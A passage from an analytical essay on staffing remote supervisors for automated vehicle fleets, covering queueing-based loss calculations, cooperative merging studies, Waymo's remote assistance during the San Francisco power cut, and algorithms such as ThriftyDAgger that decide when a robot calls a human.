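| Supervisors | Calls that find nobody free | Lost calls, out of 600 an hour | Time each supervisor is busy |
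|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 171 an hour | 72% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 11 an hour | 49% |
| 14 | 0.047% | one every 3½ hours | 36% |
| 20 | 0.000026% | one every nine months | 25% |

Five supervisors miss more than a quarter of the calls and still spend 28% of their time waiting. Doubling the team cuts missed calls about fifteenfold. After that, each further supervisor brings a larger proportional improvement than the last, because an extra person multiplies the missed share by roughly *A*/*k*. The fourteenth supervisor cuts it to about a third of its previous value, and the twentieth to a quarter. Going from 99.95% coverage to better than 99.9999% therefore takes only six more people. But every supervisor becomes less busy as the team grows, and the previous section gives reasons to worry about supervisors with little to do.

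Hickert, Li and Wu attach an unnecessary condition to the formula. They require λ to be smaller than μ, so that calls arrive more slowly than a single supervisor could complete them. This would exclude the example above, in which ten calls arrive each minute and one supervisor completes two, along with every other case where the offered load is 1 or more, which is where a team is most useful. Such a limit matters when calls can wait, because the line grows forever if calls arrive faster than the whole team can handle them. Here a call that arrives when nobody is free disappears, so the number in progress can never exceed *k*, and the formula holds at any load. The textbook applies it even to loads larger than the team. The condition is harmless in practice. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) repeat it in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, even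 though their simulated California traffic keeps about 11 supervisors busy on average in one scenario for Los Angeles County.

### Sharing supervisors between regions

The formula doesn't depend on which ramp a call comes from. If the same share of merges triggers a call, ten ramps with 1,000 cars an hour each produce the same load as a hundred ramps with 100 cars an hour each. One team can therefore serve many ramps, and more efficiently than several small teams could.

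Suppose two regions each have an offered load of 5, and at least 99.9% of calls in each must reach a free supervisor. With separate teams, each region needs 14 supervisors, or 28 in total, and one region sometimes loses calls while the other's supervisors sit idle. If they share one team, the load is 10 and they need only 21. The two regions are seldom at their busiest in the same half-minute, so a shared team needs less spare capacity.

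The advantage of pooling supervisors grows with size. According to the textbook, a load of 20 (an average of 20 calls in progress) needs 30 supervisors, or 50% more than the load, to lose no more than 1% of calls. A load of 1,000 needs 1,029, or 3% more. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) surveys the mathematics behind such savings, which also apply to airport check-in desks, hospital beds and data centres. Competing car companies might not want to merge their teams completely. *Sharing within limits* (2018) analyses an arrangement in which two operators manage their own calls but share some of their servers (here, supervisors).

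Pooling supervisors helps when calls surge in one region, but if the operator has used it to cut staff, there is less spare capacity to absorb a surge in both regions at once. Suppose the load in one of the two regions doubles from 5 to 10, perhaps because of a football match. The shared team of 21 then misses about 3.2% of all calls, compared with 3.8% for two separate teams of 14. If the load doubles in both regions, the shared team misses 13% and the separate teams miss 5.7%.

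### Cars that make room

Reducing the number of calls also improves coverage. An automated car on the highway is as unpredictable to a car on the ramp as a human-driven one, unless the two cars can communicate. If the highway car can transmit its planned path, the ramp car only has to allow for where that car will be in five seconds, rather than everywhere it might be. The stretch of road that triggers a call then shrinks from 162.5 metres to roughly the length of the car, plus any safety margin.

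Hickert, Li and Wu go further and let automated cars on the highway cooperate. A cooperating car speeds up or slows down so that it is not at the merge point when the ramp car gets there. If it slows down to leave a gap, it also keeps the human drivers behind it from reaching the merge point, because nobody can overtake on a single-lane road.

Their theorem gives the chance that one particular human-driven car will still trigger a call when there are *S* cooperating cars on the ring, all placed at random:

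$$P(\text{one human-driven car triggers a call}) = \frac{1-(1-d)^{S+1}}{S+1}$$

They derive this by integrating over all possible positions, but there is a shorter way. The human-driven car causes a call only if it is within reach of the merge point and no cooperating car is ahead of it, which makes it the nearest of the *S* + 1 cars. With *d* = 0.1 and *S* = 5, the chance that the nearest of the six cars is within reach is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 0.469. Each car is equally likely to be the nearest, so the chance that the human-driven car causes a call is a sixth of this, or 0.078. Without blocking, it would be 0.1.

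The reduction from 0.1 to 0.078 looks modest, and 0.078 is the chance for only one of the many human-driven cars on a ring. Hickert, Li and Wu add up the chances for all the human-driven cars to get an upper limit on the chance of a call. If 5 of the 16 cars on the ring cooperate and people drive the other 11, the limit is 11 × 0.078 = 0.86. The sum overstates the chance because it counts a merge twice when two human-driven cars are within reach.

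The shorter method also gives the exact answer under the same assumptions. A merge triggers a call only when the nearest of all 16 cars has a human driver and is within reach, which has a probability of 11/16 × (1 − 0.9¹⁶), or 0.56. If none of the cars could communicate or cooperate, the probability would be 0.81. Cooperation therefore reduces the number of calls by 5/16, the same as the share of cars that cooperate.

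As a fleet grows, the number of calls depends on *p*, the share of cars that are automated. Without communication or cooperation, calls rise in proportion to *p*, because every automated car makes its own merges. With cooperation, they are proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), because the automated cars already on the highway also prevent calls. The table applies this to a region with constant total traffic, where the load is 5 when 30% of cars are automated but do not cooperate.

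| Automated cars | Load without cooperation | Supervisors for 99.9% coverage | Load with cooperation | Supervisors for 99.9% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.0 | 14 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 19 | 4.2 | 12 |
| 70% | 11.7 | 24 | 3.5 | 11 |

With cooperation, the same 11 supervisors can serve the region at 30% or 70% automation, even though it has more than twice as many automated cars at 70%. Supervision is hardest when about half the cars are automated. In their own, more detailed calculations, Hickert, Li and Wu similarly found that coverage by a fixed team was worst when human-driven and automated cars were about equally common.

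In their best-known result, with 30% of cars automated, a team of supervisors answered 99.9999% of calls when the cars cooperated and just over 90% when they did not. MIT News reported that the higher figure corresponds to one supervisor for every 47 automated cars.

The contrast is much greater than the one in the table, partly because Hickert, Li and Wu assumed a more favourable arrangement of traffic for this result, in which human drivers tend to bunch up behind a cooperating car that can block them. With five cooperating cars, this arrangement lowers the chance that a given human-driven car triggers a call from 0.1 to 0.052, instead of to 0.078.

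The rest of the contrast comes from the loss formula, in which a moderate change in load greatly changes the share of calls missed. A team of 45, the size in one of the paper's charts, misses about one call in ten at a load of 44 and about one in a million at a load of 20. Cooperation would produce that whole difference if it cut the load by a little more than half.

Wu told MIT News that preventing the need for supervision is "actually the best way to improve reliability". How far this is true depends on how many cars cooperate. In the region with a load of 5, ten supervisors miss 1.8% of calls. If 30% of cars cooperate, the same ten miss 0.23%, about the same as if the operator hired two or three more people. At 70%, cooperation has the same effect as 13 supervisors. Early on, when few cars can cooperate, hiring may well be easier.

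### How much depends on the assumptions

The calculation places cars uniformly around the ring, whereas real traffic bunches. Bunching can reduce the number of calls because it leaves long gaps between groups. If the 16 cars travelled in four tight groups of four, a group would be within reach of a given merge point about 34% of the time, compared with 81% for uniformly scattered cars. But traffic often bunches at the merge point itself, where joining cars slow everyone down, and then calls become more frequent. Hickert, Li and Wu exclude this case by confining their results to free-flowing highways. Some of their results also place the merging car at random along the ramp, which they admit is doubtful because a car that has to give way spends longer near the end.

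Cars also move during a merge, so a highway car that is out of reach when the ramp car first comes within range may be in reach a few seconds later. The chance of a call is therefore higher over the whole approach than in a snapshot, so the load estimates are somewhat low.

Cooperation relies on further assumptions. A cooperating car that is already close to the merge point at high speed cannot slow down in time to block anyone. A car that can slow down in time must brake gently enough for the driver behind to react. The analysis assumes that it does, so any rear-end collisions caused by the braking would not appear in the results. The ring also has no second lane from which an impatient driver could move into the gap.

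The assumption about the length of calls matters less than Hickert, Li and Wu feared, because the loss formula depends only on the average length. Their derivation uses an exponential distribution, in which very short calls are common, and they point out that a real supervisor rarely finishes in almost no time. But as the textbook explains, calls that all last exactly 30 seconds produce the same losses as calls of widely varying length with the same average.

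The timing of calls matters much more. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* notes that a team misses more calls than the formula predicts if they come in clusters. Suppose the region's ten calls a minute arrive in pairs, as they might when two automated cars follow each other down a ramp. With exponential call lengths, fourteen supervisors then miss about 0.5% of calls, ten times as many as before. If the calls arrive in threes, the team misses 1.6%. The average load is 5 in every case, so an operator who measured only the average would not anticipate the extra missed calls.

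Some designs deliberately call on several operators at once. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) describes one such scheme. When a car predicts trouble, a computer simulates several ways the next moments could go and sends each to a different operator. The car then has a response ready for whichever one occurs, but a single request occupies several people. Demand would be most concentrated in an emergency that affected every vehicle. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that such an emergency would produce 147,000 requests for 19,072 remote drivers if automated systems did all driving in the United States.

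The calculation also requires a list of dangerous places. The locations of on-ramps are known, and an operator could add construction zones, school zones and places with many past accidents. But the list can't include a mattress that falls off a truck on a quiet stretch of road, and the reachability rule for merges would not call a supervisor. Hickert, Li and Wu leave unforeseen events out of their study, so the staffing figures apply to a car that can already handle everything between merges. The 99.9999% is a share of the merges that trigger a call, not of all the hazards on a trip.

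Finally, the calculation ends when a supervisor answers, but very high coverage adds little if that person then fails to recognise the danger. Reachability makes such failures more likely because it produces many harmless calls. Each of the 14 supervisors in the example takes about 43 calls an hour. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, each supervisor would meet a hazard about once every 23 working hours. Hazards would then be ten times rarer than in the dashcam experiment, where people missed more than half of them.

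They must also act quickly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of experiments on drivers who take over from automation, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, well inside the five-second horizon. But the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the driver and the situation. These drivers were also sitting in the car, while a remote supervisor who has just finished with one car has to understand a different road before acting. The supervisors in Coventry, who were under less time pressure, took 13 seconds to respond.

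A longer horizon would give supervisors more time, and in dense traffic it would add relatively few calls. With the speeds used earlier, extending it from five seconds to eight increases the highway car's reach from 162.5 to 272 metres. On a ring with 16 other cars, this raises the share of merges that trigger a call from 81% to 95%, or about a sixth more calls. At busy times, an operator could instead drop the reachability rule and book a supervisor for every merge, which would mean about 23% more calls than with the five-second horizon. A car's route shows several minutes in advance where it will merge, so the operator could book early enough for calls to queue. On an empty road at night, the same policy would waste most of the supervisors' time, because nearly every merge would have no other car nearby.

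## Do the staffing estimates hold for real traffic and real fleets?

The one-lane ring simplifies the mathematics, but real highways have several lanes, rush hours and unevenly spaced ramps. Hickert and colleagues' 2024 study replaced the ring with a day of interstate traffic in three California counties and calculated how many supervisors the merges would have required.

### One Wednesday in California

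The DISCES study (Data-Informed Safety-Critical Event Simulation) starts from roadside sensor counts for Wednesday, 1 August 2018, in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. The sensors counted passing vehicles but did not record where they joined or left the highway. A program therefore searched for routes that roughly matched the counts, and a traffic simulator moved every car along its route, second by second, for 24 hours. The simulated traffic should resemble that Wednesday's but does not reproduce it exactly. The network has 1,097 merge points, including on-ramps and places where a highway loses a lane.

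In each run, 25%, 50% or 75% of the cars were automated, all of the same type. Unconnected cars drove like human-driven ones and transmitted nothing. Connected cars transmitted their planned paths, as in the ring study. Cooperative cars did too, and also changed lanes to let a merging car in when there was space. A merging car called a supervisor under the same reachability rule as before, with a five-second horizon.

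For Los Angeles County, with half the cars automated, the results were as follows:

| Who gets a supervisor | Most supervisors needed at once | Average over the day |
|---|---|---|
| Every automated car, for its whole trip | 10,181 | 5,317 |
| Every merge | 60 | 20 |
| Merges where a collision is possible, unconnected cars | 48 | 16.2 |
| The same, connected cars | 41 | 11.5 |
| The same, cooperative cars | 36 | 11.3 |

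Hickert and colleagues emphasise that their scheme needs over 99% fewer supervisors than one per car. Nearly all of that reduction comes from ignoring the cars while they cruise, which lowers the number of supervisors from 10,181 to 60. Reachability, connection and cooperation together cut the 60 by 40%, to 36. Across all the counties and adoption rates, this further cut ranges from 34% to 73%. In the drop from 48 to 36, connection accounts for seven supervisors and cooperation for five, although cooperation barely changes the daily average.

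In two cases, the peak number of supervisors needed was higher with cooperative cars than with cars that were only connected. San Bernardino County at 50% adoption needed 33 instead of 27, and Orange County at 25% needed 24 instead of 22. Hickert and colleagues suggest that cooperation may matter less on San Bernardino's emptier highways, but that cannot explain the result in Orange County, the most densely populated of the three counties. Chance may explain part of both results, because each peak is the busiest moment of a single simulated day. On average, San Bernardino needed 7.3 supervisors either way, and Orange County needed slightly fewer with cooperation.

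The study also measures the gain in "nines" of reliability. Coverage of 99.9% has three nines and 99.99% has four, so each extra nine means a tenfold fall in missed calls. Hickert and colleagues took the busiest hour for each county and adoption rate and applied the loss formula to the unconnected and the cooperative fleet. They gave both fleets the team that the cooperative fleet needed at its peak, which was 36 people in the Los Angeles example. The cooperative fleet had 3.67 more nines on average. But the gain was one nine at 25% adoption, four at 50% and six at 75%, so a region with few automated cars would gain much less than the average. The figure also includes the benefit of connection, and it depends on a team size chosen to suit the cooperative fleet.

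The paper defines the supervisors' "service rate" as the average time per merge, which is the reciprocal of the rate used in the formula. To avoid this confusion, the right-hand column of the table gives the offered load, averaged over the day. With a load of 11.3, supervisors in a team of 36 are busy 31% of the time on average.

### What the count omits

At its peak, the Los Angeles fleet had about 280 cars for each of the 36 supervisors, roughly six times the 47 cars per supervisor in the ring study. Much of the difference probably comes from the length of a call. The simulation counts a supervisor as busy only while a collision is possible within five seconds. At the speeds in the earlier example, a ramp car covers its 112.5-metre reach in less than six seconds, whereas the ring study allowed 15 to 60 seconds per merge. If calls took 30 seconds, the average load in Los Angeles would be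 roughly five times as high, and more than 50 supervisors would be busy at a typical moment, far more than the team of 36. Even then, there would be nearly a hundred cars on the road for every busy supervisor, so it would still make sense to call people only at merges.

Hickert and colleagues leave fatigue, breaks and the pause between calls to later work. They expect the gap between average and peak demand to ease the supervisors' task, but it could also leave them bored. The figure of 36 supervisors is the number on duty at once. Filling one position day and night takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours a week, so filling all 36 would take about 150, though a fleet operator could leave some positions empty at night.

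The estimates' largest omission is every hazard other than merging. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The reachability rule would not have triggered a call for human help in either situation.

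### Answering a question or driving the car

Robotaxi companies already employ remote staff, but mostly for *remote assistance* rather than *remote driving*. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. Remote assistance means answering questions sent by the car, for instance by confirming that a road is closed or suggesting a path around a parked truck. The car continues to drive itself and may reject the answer.

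Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey. Almost all said their staff could not drive a vehicle remotely. The main exception was Tesla, whose operators may take direct control as a last resort, but only when the vehicle is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they may never exceed 10. Waymo had a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

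Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most useful staffing figures. In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. The fleet drove over four million miles a week. It has since grown by about half, so the ratio may have changed.

The similarity between Waymo's one agent per 43 vehicles and the ring study's one per 47 is a coincidence. Waymo states in its letter that requests for help "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance", which is what a merge supervisor would do. Answering a car's question takes an agent only a few seconds, and the car can usually wait for the answer. The 3,000 vehicles also include some that were parked or charging, so there were fewer than 43 moving cars per agent.

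A signal from a Waymo car took about 150 milliseconds to reach the company's American centres and about 250 to reach those in the Philippines, where about half the agents worked. This delay hardly matters when a car is stationary and waiting for guidance. But a car merging at 30 metres per second would travel 15 metres while its video reached the Philippines and the agent's command came back, even if the agent reacted instantly. The current operation of these fleets therefore doesn't show that remote staff could rescue a car from a bad merge.

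Remote advice can still cause harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report that Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### How often do the cars ask?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help their vehicles. The last widely quoted figure is from 2023, when Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, averaged one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. Waymo says its rate per mile has fallen substantially, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

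The staffing figures do not show how often the cars request help either. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 miles for each of the 70 agents on duty. If Waymo's cars requested help as often as Cruise's did, each agent would receive a request every 26 to 53 seconds. Agents who spent ten seconds on each request would be busy less than 40% of the time, so 70 agents could serve the fleet whether requests were constant or very rare.

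The reasons cars need remote help also change as the cars improve. Motional, another of the seven, wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. An operator that plans its staffing from last year's calls may therefore train people for the wrong problems. Waymo sends each request only to an agent certified for that type, which helps ensure a competent answer but gives up some of the benefit of pooling agents.

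### When the lights went out in San Francisco

The loss formula assumes that cars call independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog left some cars standing in already congested streets.

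Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the area without power. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above usual, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these were at dark signals, and some were probably in ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

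*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two and a half hours of call time on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, though it acknowledged it could not fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

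Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Stopping to request confirmation would have been a sensible precaution for one car at one broken light. Waymo had introduced these requests early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. Pooling offered limited protection, because the 829 vehicles were more than a quarter of the fleet that Waymo reported two months later.

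Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if agents handle each car as a separate case. The blocking also makes calls longer just when there are more of them, which adds further to the workload.

A surge can also happen without a power cut, because cars that share software can all fail together even when nothing unusual is happening on the road. On 31 March 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China, and Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026).

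### A tenfold surge

Waymo has not published the size of its surge, but the loss formula shows how a surge would affect the region from the previous section, where the load is normally 5. The table compares the teams of 14 and 20.

| Offered load | Calls missed by 14 supervisors | Calls missed by 20 supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (an ordinary day) | 0.047% | 0.000026% |
| 10 (twice as many calls) | 5.7% | 0.19% |
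| 25 (five times as many) | 48% | 28% |
| 50 (ten times as many) | 73% | 61% |

The six extra people reduce missed calls by a factor of about 1,800 on an ordinary day, but only by about a sixth in a tenfold surge. Once the load is several times the size of the team, everyone is busy almost all the time, and each additional person answers only one more person's share of calls. To keep coverage at 99.9% throughout the surge, the region would need 71 supervisors, of whom about five would be busy on an ordinary day.

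Suppose such a surge happens once a year and lasts one hour. In that hour, 14 supervisors miss about 4,400 of the 6,000 calls, more than the roughly 2,500 they miss in the rest of the year. Twenty supervisors miss only one or two calls a year in ordinary traffic, but they still miss about 3,700 during the surge. Their coverage over the whole year is then about 99.93%, compared with 99.99997% without the surge. A claim of six nines therefore depends mostly on no such hour occurring, which a formula that assumes independent calls cannot establish.

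These figures assume that calls disappear if no supervisor is free. But robotaxis that need help wait for it, as Waymo's did, so the calls accumulate. In the surge, 100 calls arrive each minute and 14 supervisors can complete 28, so the queue grows by 72 a minute. It stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that few are left to make new calls. A missed merge lasts a few seconds and usually ends well, but a waiting car may block the traffic behind it, including ambulances.

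### Fewer calls instead of more staff

Waymo told the regulator about two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that managers can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they ask less often. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo added at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had trained more hotline staff and begun to triage problems by urgency. It declined to say how many remote operators it had for each vehicle, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

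Marking the blackout costs less than hiring dozens of people to wait for the next one, and it helps most when there are the most calls. But it also lets the cars cross more dark intersections without a human check. The thousands of successful crossings suggest that the check was mostly unnecessary, but it may occasionally have prevented a crash, in which case the city has given up some protection to keep traffic moving. Waymo has not published the figures that would settle this. The alert also covers only dark signals, while San Francisco's planners are equally concerned about earthquakes and communications network failures.

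Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. This should work well when demand for help builds up over an hour. It is less useful once cars are stuck, because they still need help to leave the road. In San Francisco, reports of incidents were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

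## How can a system decide when to call a human?

Waymo's cars asked for help at dark traffic lights because of a rule based on a type of place. A different rule might have produced fewer calls during the San Francisco power cut, but it would have needed some other sign of danger.

### What a gate can measure

The simplest approach is to call a human whenever the car reaches a place or begins a manoeuvre that engineers have listed as risky, such as a highway merge. Hickert and colleagues narrow this rule with a reachability check, so that a merge triggers a call only if a collision is physically possible. Engineers can easily inspect such a rule, and it doesn't depend on how certain the car's software is. But it cannot catch dangers that aren't on the list.

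Another signal is novelty. A program that learned to drive from examples is least reliable in situations where it had few examples. To find these situations, engineers train several copies of the program on different random samples of the examples and compare their outputs. On a familiar bend, five copies might output steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, a variance of 0.4. At a strange junction, they might output −10, 0, 4, 6 and 15 degrees, a variance of about 66. The gate calls a person when the variance is high.

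A gate can also predict failure directly. *AURA* (2026), a system for navigating cities, draws the planned path onto the front camera image and flags the moment for a takeover if obstacles or walls cover more than 10% of the path. *TakeAD* (2025) uses a stronger check in the driving simulator CARLA. A second, rule-based driver runs in the background and takes over for two seconds when the first one gets into trouble. The second driver reads every car's exact position from the simulator, which is impossible on a real road.

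Finally, the person can decide when to step in. Roboticists call this "human-gated" control. It requires someone to watch all the time, and attention lapses during long watches. Some automated gates therefore imitate the person's decisions to step in. The classifiers that decide which of an AI agent's actions need a user's permission are also gates, but they judge commands instead of road scenes.

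### ThriftyDAgger, step by step

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that decides when to call a person based on how unfamiliar the situation is and how likely the robot is to fail. The user chooses how often it calls. The robot first learns a task by imitating a person, then practises and learns from what the person does when called.

The novelty score is the variance among several copies of the robot's control program, as in the steering example. The risk score comes from a separate network that estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task from its present state *s* if it takes action *a*:

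$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

The network learns *Q̂* by working backwards from the goal. At the goal, the target value is 1. Everywhere else, the target is the network's estimate for the next state, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1. A state from which the robot is certain to succeed in *k* steps has a value of γ*ᵏ*. With a discount of 0.99, certain success in 100 steps gives a value of only 0.37 and a "risk" of 0.63. Hoque and colleagues need the score only to distinguish riskier states from safer ones, so it doesn't matter that it isn't a probability of failure.

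The user sets a budget, such as calls on 1% of time steps. The algorithm then sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the 99th percentile of their scores across all the states the robot has visited so far. After 10,000 steps, the robot would call if the current state's novelty or risk was higher than in all but 100 of those states.

Each signal receives the full budget, so total calls can reach almost twice the budget if the two signals flag different states. This is roughly what happened in the main experiment, where novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, a total of 1.94%. Anyone with a strict limit of 1% would have to divide it between the signals.

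The rules for handing control back to the robot are stricter than those for calling the human. The robot's proposed action must be close to what the person is doing, and the risk must be below the median for earlier states. Without these stricter rules, control could pass back and forth every few steps. A thermostat avoids similar rapid switching by turning the heating off at a higher temperature than it turns it on.

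In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. It began with 30 demonstrations and practised for 10,000 steps with a person available. The table shows how often the robot succeeded alone after training, and how much help it received per successful run during training. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier algorithms that call a person when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the person's.

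| Gate | Unaided successes in 100 | Interventions per run | Human actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |
| The person decides | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 0.79 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 0.99 | 7.8 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than SafeDAgger but kept them for about 50 actions at a time instead of five, so it saves effort only when switching is slow. Hoque and colleagues' own measure of burden adds a fixed delay to every intervention. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger burdens the person less than SafeDAgger if the delay is longer than about eight steps, and less than LazyDAgger only if it is longer than about 52. ThriftyDAgger also learned from twice as many human actions as the robot whose supervisor decided when to step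 in, so better-timed calls may not explain the whole difference between 73 and 57.

The robot's success rate after training, when it had a person on call, is more relevant to oversight. It succeeded in all 20 runs with both signals, 18 with novelty alone and 12 with risk alone, so the risk signal evidently missed many failures when used alone.

Ten people then supervised three of these simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots finished 9.2 tasks on average and the person matched 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the next best method, they finished 5.1 tasks and matched 21 pairs. Calling people at the right moment also worked better than having them watch constantly, at least with three robots. When participants gave up the game and watched all three continuously, the robots finished only 5.1 tasks.

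ThriftyDAgger is now dated, and newer papers use it as a baseline. Its small networks learned one task from a few thousand examples, whereas the robots in recent experiments run large models already trained on many tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that ThriftyDAgger's success depends on the accuracy of both estimates. Even with better estimates, a budget would still fix the number of calls regardless of the number of hazards. A robot that has become very reliable still calls for help in its most unusual 1% of moments, and a robot that drives into a storm still uses thresholds based on calmer days.

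### Successors in driving and robotics

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tested a successor called AIM in MetaDrive, a simulator in which a car must reach its destination through heavy traffic and obstacles. AIM learns where an expert would step in by training a network to score the expert's actions −1 and the car's own actions +1 when they differ clearly from the expert's. The training also passes high scores back to the moments that lead up to a mistake, so the car can call a human before it makes one. Without this step, success on test routes fell from 82% to 57%.

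With about 2,000 steps of expert help, cars trained with AIM succeeded on 82% of test routes, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. The expert was in control for slightly more of the training steps with AIM (24%) than with ThriftyDAgger (21%), but AIM called at better moments. Its calls came near traffic cones and roadblocks, while ThriftyDAgger also called on clear, straight road.

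The "expert" in these tests was another neural network, which never tired and answered every call correctly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did no experiments with people. In their experiments, calls became rarer as the car improved, but the formula alone does not explain why, because the threshold is still a quantile, set at the top 5% of scores.

Two gates from autumn 2026 were tested on robot arms instead of cars. One of them, *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), monitors the signals inside the control model that pass from the part that interprets images and instructions to the part that chooses movements. It records these signals during successful demonstrations and finds the main directions in which they vary. The robot calls a human when the current signals depart too far from those directions.

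The threshold then changes with experience. If the expert's first move after taking over is to undo what the robot just did, the call came too late, so the threshold falls. If the robot would have done the same as the expert, the call came too early, so the threshold rises. This works for a robot arm that can put a misplaced block back, but a car may have crashed before the feedback arrives.

How well the gate worked depended heavily on the model it monitored. Zhao and colleagues used a measure that reaches 100% when a gate ranks every failed run above every successful one. On the same task, their gate scored 96% with one control model, 91% with a second and 61% with a third. With the third model it scored 100% on a different task, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of how well the gate will work in another.

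*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model to decide when to call, rather than the control model's own signals. The separate model estimates how much of the task is complete from the camera video and the instruction. The robot calls a human if the estimate drops sharply, as when the robot lets go of an object, or fails to rise over a longer period, as when the arm repeatedly misses its grasp. The same settings worked on eight tasks, four of them with real robots. After two rounds of practice and correction, the real robots succeeded alone in 80%, 40%, 45% and 90% of attempts at the four tasks, compared with 55%, 25%, 50% and 80% for ThriftyDAgger. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a difference of five points is a single attempt.

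In simulation, the gate reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96% on each of four tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it left alone. Failures were common in these tests. If the gate flagged 96% of failures and 4% of successes in a system that failed once in a thousand runs, only about one call in 43 would be for an actual failure.

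Li and colleagues also state that the gate reacts only once a failure has begun, and that repeated failed grasps may continue for several seconds before it calls a human. A gate like this could detect a delivery robot stuck at a kerb, but it would be no use in a five-second merge, where progress might not drop until the collision.

### Choosing which robot to help

A gate for one robot decides whether to call a human. In a fleet, several robots may need help at once, so somebody also has to decide which one to help first.

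Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, learned this from people's own choices. Participants first managed four simulated robots in a maze with hazards and could take control of any of them. The program gave each robot a score φ and assumed that people choose robot *i* with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\varphi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\varphi_j}}$$

The denominator covers all the robots the person could have chosen. This matters because someone who helps one robot may be neglecting another that also needs help. A plain classifier would treat the neglected robot as an example of one that needed no help. In trials with a simulated operator and 12 robots, the comparative model picked the robot that the operator's true preferences favored 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the plain classifier.

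Twelve people then managed 12 robots each, and the fleet did significantly better when the program chose which robot to help. In a pilot, the program only highlighted the robot it recommended, but participants found this confusing and preferred to be switched automatically. The method assumes that people choose well when they have only four robots to watch. If they overlook a type of danger with four, the program will learn to overlook it with 12. The program also always picks a robot to help, even when every robot is safe.

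Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended the problem to several supervisors and measured success by the "return on human effort":

$$\text{return} = \frac{\text{supervisors}}{\text{robots}} \times \frac{\text{total reward}}{1 + \text{total human time}}$$

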